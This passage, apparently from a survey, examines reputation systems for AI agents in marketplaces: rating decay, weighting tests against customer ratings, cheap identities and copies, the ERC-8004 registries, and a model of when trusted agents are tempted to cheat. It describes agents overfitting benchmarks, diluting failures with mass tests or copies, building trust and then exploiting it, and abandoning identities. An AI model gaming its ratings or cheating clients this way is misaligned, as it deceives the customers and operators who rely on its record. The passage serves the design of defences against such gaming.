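| 230 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

This suits an agent that may have changed while it was away. Nobody has evidence that it got worse, but its first new results count for much more than they would have before. But Johnson's formula for voting weight combines the score with an EigenTrust value, and neither depends on how much evidence remains. An agent that returns with a new model after a long absence can therefore cast its first votes with its old influence, which Johnson intended the decay to prevent.

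Johnson tested part of the design on 100 simulated agents, including honest voters, careless voters, and some that built up trust and then exploited it. When 40% were honest, 82.6% of the items accepted by the full system were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. When only 25% were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Removing only the reputation weights lowered the full system's figure by 3.2 percentage points in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Johnson never varied the decay rate, so the results support weighting votes by reputation but don't show that decay helped.

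### Ratings from automatic tests

Chiu and colleagues built AI-Work, a simulated labour market in which AI agents bid for jobs and the platform chooses between them by price and reputation. Reputation is a beta reputation score with a decay factor of 0.85 per observation, which gives a half-life of 4.3 observations. The score starts from the community's average instead of a fixed 0.5.

An agent can also skip bidding for a round to train. It then takes a benchmark test, and the result goes into its public score. If a test counts as much as a paid job, 15 good test results cut the weight of a failed job to less than a tenth. In AI-Work, an agent gives up a round of income each time it trains. Where tests are free, an agent could take enough of them to make its failures barely affect its score.

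The experiments concerned bidding strategy and market rules more than forgetting. Eight language models competed over 100 rounds, and a better rating did not always bring more work. GPT-5 took 14.2% of the market with an average rating of 2.80 out of 5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 10.9% with 3.36. Chiu and colleagues also tried a decay factor of 0.7. With either factor, revealing past winning prices lowered bids, and paying for performance made clients better off. But skills in AI-Work only improve, so the experiments did not test either factor on an agent that got worse after an update.

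Automatic tests can also outnumber other evidence so heavily that it barely affects an agent's score. Suppose an agent takes 200 tests a day and passes 95% of them, while five customers a day rate it and only three are satisfied. A plain average of all these results is 94%. Recency weighting doesn't help, because the tests are as recent as the customers' ratings. If each customer's rating counted as much as 40 tests, the average would be 78%.

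*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes weights of this kind for agents that do software work. It warns that agents can overfit to known benchmarks and pass standard tests without real competence, and suggests generating new tests continually. Each rating in its framework includes a measure of how rigorous the check was. Expert review ranks highest, followed by automated testing and then static analysis, which inspects code without running it.

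The framework also keeps a separate record for each type of work. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security audits. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts approved 85% of the audits. For an audit of a contract that handles $10 million, the first agent would probably rank higher on a single overall score, but the second ranks higher when security audits are recorded separately.

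Chishti and colleagues say that ratings within a record should count for more if they are recent and come from rigorous checks. They give no formula and have not tested the framework. A designer would have to convert the ranking of checks into numerical weights. The designer would also have to choose a slow enough decay rate, because each separate record contains fewer ratings than a combined one. For an agent that does one security audit a week, a half-life of seven days gives an effective sample size of three.

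### Copies and cheap identities

A successful AI agent can take on many jobs at once by running copies of itself. In AI-Work, this concentrated the work on a few agents when every job needed the same skill. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal shares and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 in that case and 0.24 when jobs were spread over 64 skills, each with its own reputation score.

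Copies of an agent also make it easier to dilute a bad rating when each new rating reduces the weight of older ones. At AI-Work's decay factor, 15 more jobs reduce a failure to less than a tenth of its original weight, and an agent with 15 copies can do those jobs simultaneously. If ratings decay with elapsed time instead, running more copies doesn't make the failure lose weight faster.

Operators can run copies of an AI system under separate names, which raises the familiar problem of new identities on a much larger scale. Krishanamachari and Rajesh, like Johnson, guarantee newcomers some influence so that new agents have a chance. If an operator with one agent out of 100 adds 100 copies, its share of a uniform baseline in the Web-of-Agents ranking rises from 1% to just over half (101 of 200). Johnson acknowledges the same weakness, since creating an identity costs almost nothing and an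 operator could create thousands. Suggested defences include registration costs, limits on how quickly anyone can create identities, and a gradual increase in newcomers' influence.

The Web-of-Agents simulations included a clique of five to ten agents that mostly called one another. The combined ranking gave the clique much less weight than a ranking by usage alone did. The clique's size was fixed, so the test did not cover an operator that keeps adding members.

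Raters can also be copies of one another, and agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, as Johnson notes, so their ratings are not independent. If each pair of ratings has correlation c, n ratings carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. Twenty ratings with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ratings, so a recent batch of agreeing reviews may contain much less information than its size suggests.

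### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

Many AI agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so they may not learn anything from a lower score. Johnson concludes that a system has to enforce its penalties directly, for example by restricting what an agent can do. A score can still influence the operator, who loses income when the agent loses customers.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, ask when that loss is enough to keep an agent honest if it can start again under a new identity. Their agent has a score F and a record depth M, both between 0 and 1. Depth measures how much recent activity supports the score. Each period, both move toward new evidence:

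F ← (1 − λ)F + λ × latest feedback

M ← (1 − ρ)M + ρ × current activity

The constants λ and ρ set how fast old evidence loses weight. In the numerical examples, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent is v = √(F × M), so an agent with a good score gets little business until it has built up a record.

An honest agent earns a fee f on this volume every period. A dishonest one takes a share θ of the volume once, pays a re-entry cost and starts again with almost no reputation. If scores change very slowly, and a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, the agent stays honest as long as

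f × v/(1 − δ) ≥ θ × v − re-entry cost + value of starting again

The value of all future fees and the amount the agent can steal both grow with v, so reputation gives the agent more to lose and also more to steal. If θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), the amount it can steal grows faster, and the most trusted agents have the strongest incentive to steal.

Gatta and colleagues also let the marketplace require a stake, a deposit proportional to volume that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The next table applies their formulas with θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a restart at F = M = 0.01. Locking up the stake costs the agent 3% of the stake's value per period. The gain and the fees are per unit of volume, and volume cannot exceed 1.

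| δ | Stake, as a share of volume | Gain from one theft | Value of all honest fees | When cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 0.70 | 0.60 | Volume above 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.57 | Never |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.54 | Never |
| 0.95 | None | 0.70 | 1.20 | Never |

In the first row, an agent with a perfect score stays honest until the depth of its record passes about 0.2, then cheats. With a 10% stake, more reputation still makes cheating more attractive, but the gain never covers the cost of re-entry. A more patient agent stays honest without a stake.

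Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model numerically. Larger stakes and greater patience generally narrowed the range of reputations where cheating was worthwhile. The slow-change formulas closely matched the full solution when λ and ρ were 0.001 but became less accurate as the rates rose to 0.2. At higher rates, the temptation to cheat could rise with reputation in one range and fall in another.

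They don't isolate the effect of faster forgetting on honesty, but their equation for depth shows one way it could affect it. With the activity rule from their numerical examples, a new identity takes about 225 periods to reach a depth of 0.5 when ρ is 0.01, and about 23 when ρ is 0.1. A record that depends mostly on recent activity is quicker to rebuild, so an agent loses less by abandoning it.

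Cheating was generally attractive over a wider range when the agent could keep its old identity than when it had to start again with a new one, even though new identities usually help cheats. This is because a fraud counts as one ordinary bad rating in this version. At λ = 0.1, it lowers a perfect score only to 0.9 and leaves the depth of the record intact, so the agent loses little business. To deter such cheating, the marketplace would have to treat a proven fraud much more severely than a normal complaint.

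Stakes make business less profitable even for agents that never cheat, which gives them less reason to invest in quality. An agent's effort also falls as its score rises, and increases with the depth of its record.

All these numbers come from chosen parameters, not from data on real agents. The model also leaves out noise in the ratings and assumes that customers respond to a score in a fixed way. But customers who understood the first row of the table would stop trusting an agent with large amounts just before cheating became worthwhile.

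### Registries and marketplaces in operation

The main public registry standard for AI agents is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, proposed in August 2025. It defines three blockchain registries, one for agents' identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of their work. Live Bitcoin News' *ERC-8004 Mainnet Launch* reports that the identity and feedback registries worked when the standard launched on Ethereum's main network, but users could not yet access the registry for independent checks. The Docs.rs page for the software library *erc8004 0.4.1* lists deployments on 16 main networks and 14 test networks.

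ERC-8004 does not prescribe a single score, so it has no single rule for weighting ratings by age. CryptoSlate compares it to a shared record of events from which each marketplace, insurer or auditor can compute its own measure of trust. One could use a lifetime average and another a half-life of a week, and the same agent could rank differently on each. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, for example, publishes a weighted average of four component scores. If a customer withdraws a rating, it no longer counts toward the feedback component, but an agent with many withdrawn ratings scores lower on the reliability component.

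Several marketplaces where AI agents bid for jobs, sell services or collect bounties also appeared in early 2026. Chiu and colleagues name ClawGig, Dotblack, ClawTasks, Clawlancer and WORQ. They say the sites are cheap to join, with limited verification and reputation systems that are still basic. They don't report any rule for how a rating's age affects its weight on these sites.

The next table separates what is running from what researchers have only simulated or specified.

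| System | Time rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's ERC-8004 | Left to whoever computes the score | Deployed |
| Web-of-Agents ranking (Krishanamachari and Rajesh) | Half-life of 1 to 7 days recommended | Simulated, with three half-lives |
| AI-Work (Chiu and colleagues) | Decay factor of 0.85 or 0.7 per observation | Simulated, with language models as agents |
| Deliberative Curation (Johnson) | About 1% per round, for good and bad outcomes alike | Partly simulated, with one decay rate; partial open-source implementation |
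| Model of temptation (Gatta and colleagues) | Exponential, for both score and depth | Theory and numerical solutions |
| AgentReputation (Chishti and colleagues) | Recent ratings count more, no formula | Specified only |

Registering an identity under ERC-8004 costs a transaction fee, which Quicknode (2026) describes as dramatically lower on networks such as Base and Mantle than on Ethereum's main network. Anyone can therefore create reviewers as well as agents. CryptoSlate reports that the specification warns of this and requires anyone requesting a summary of an agent's feedback to specify which reviewers to include.

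Owners can also sell an ERC-8004 identity along with its reputation. A commenter in the forum thread *ERC-8004* imagines buying a trading agent with a perfect rating and a past profit of 200%, then running the same software on another machine and losing money. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would make identities non-transferable. A milder remedy would treat a sale like a new version and carry over only part of the record. The blockchain records every transfer, so a marketplace can tell when an identity has been sold, but not when an operator replaces an agent's model without announcing it.
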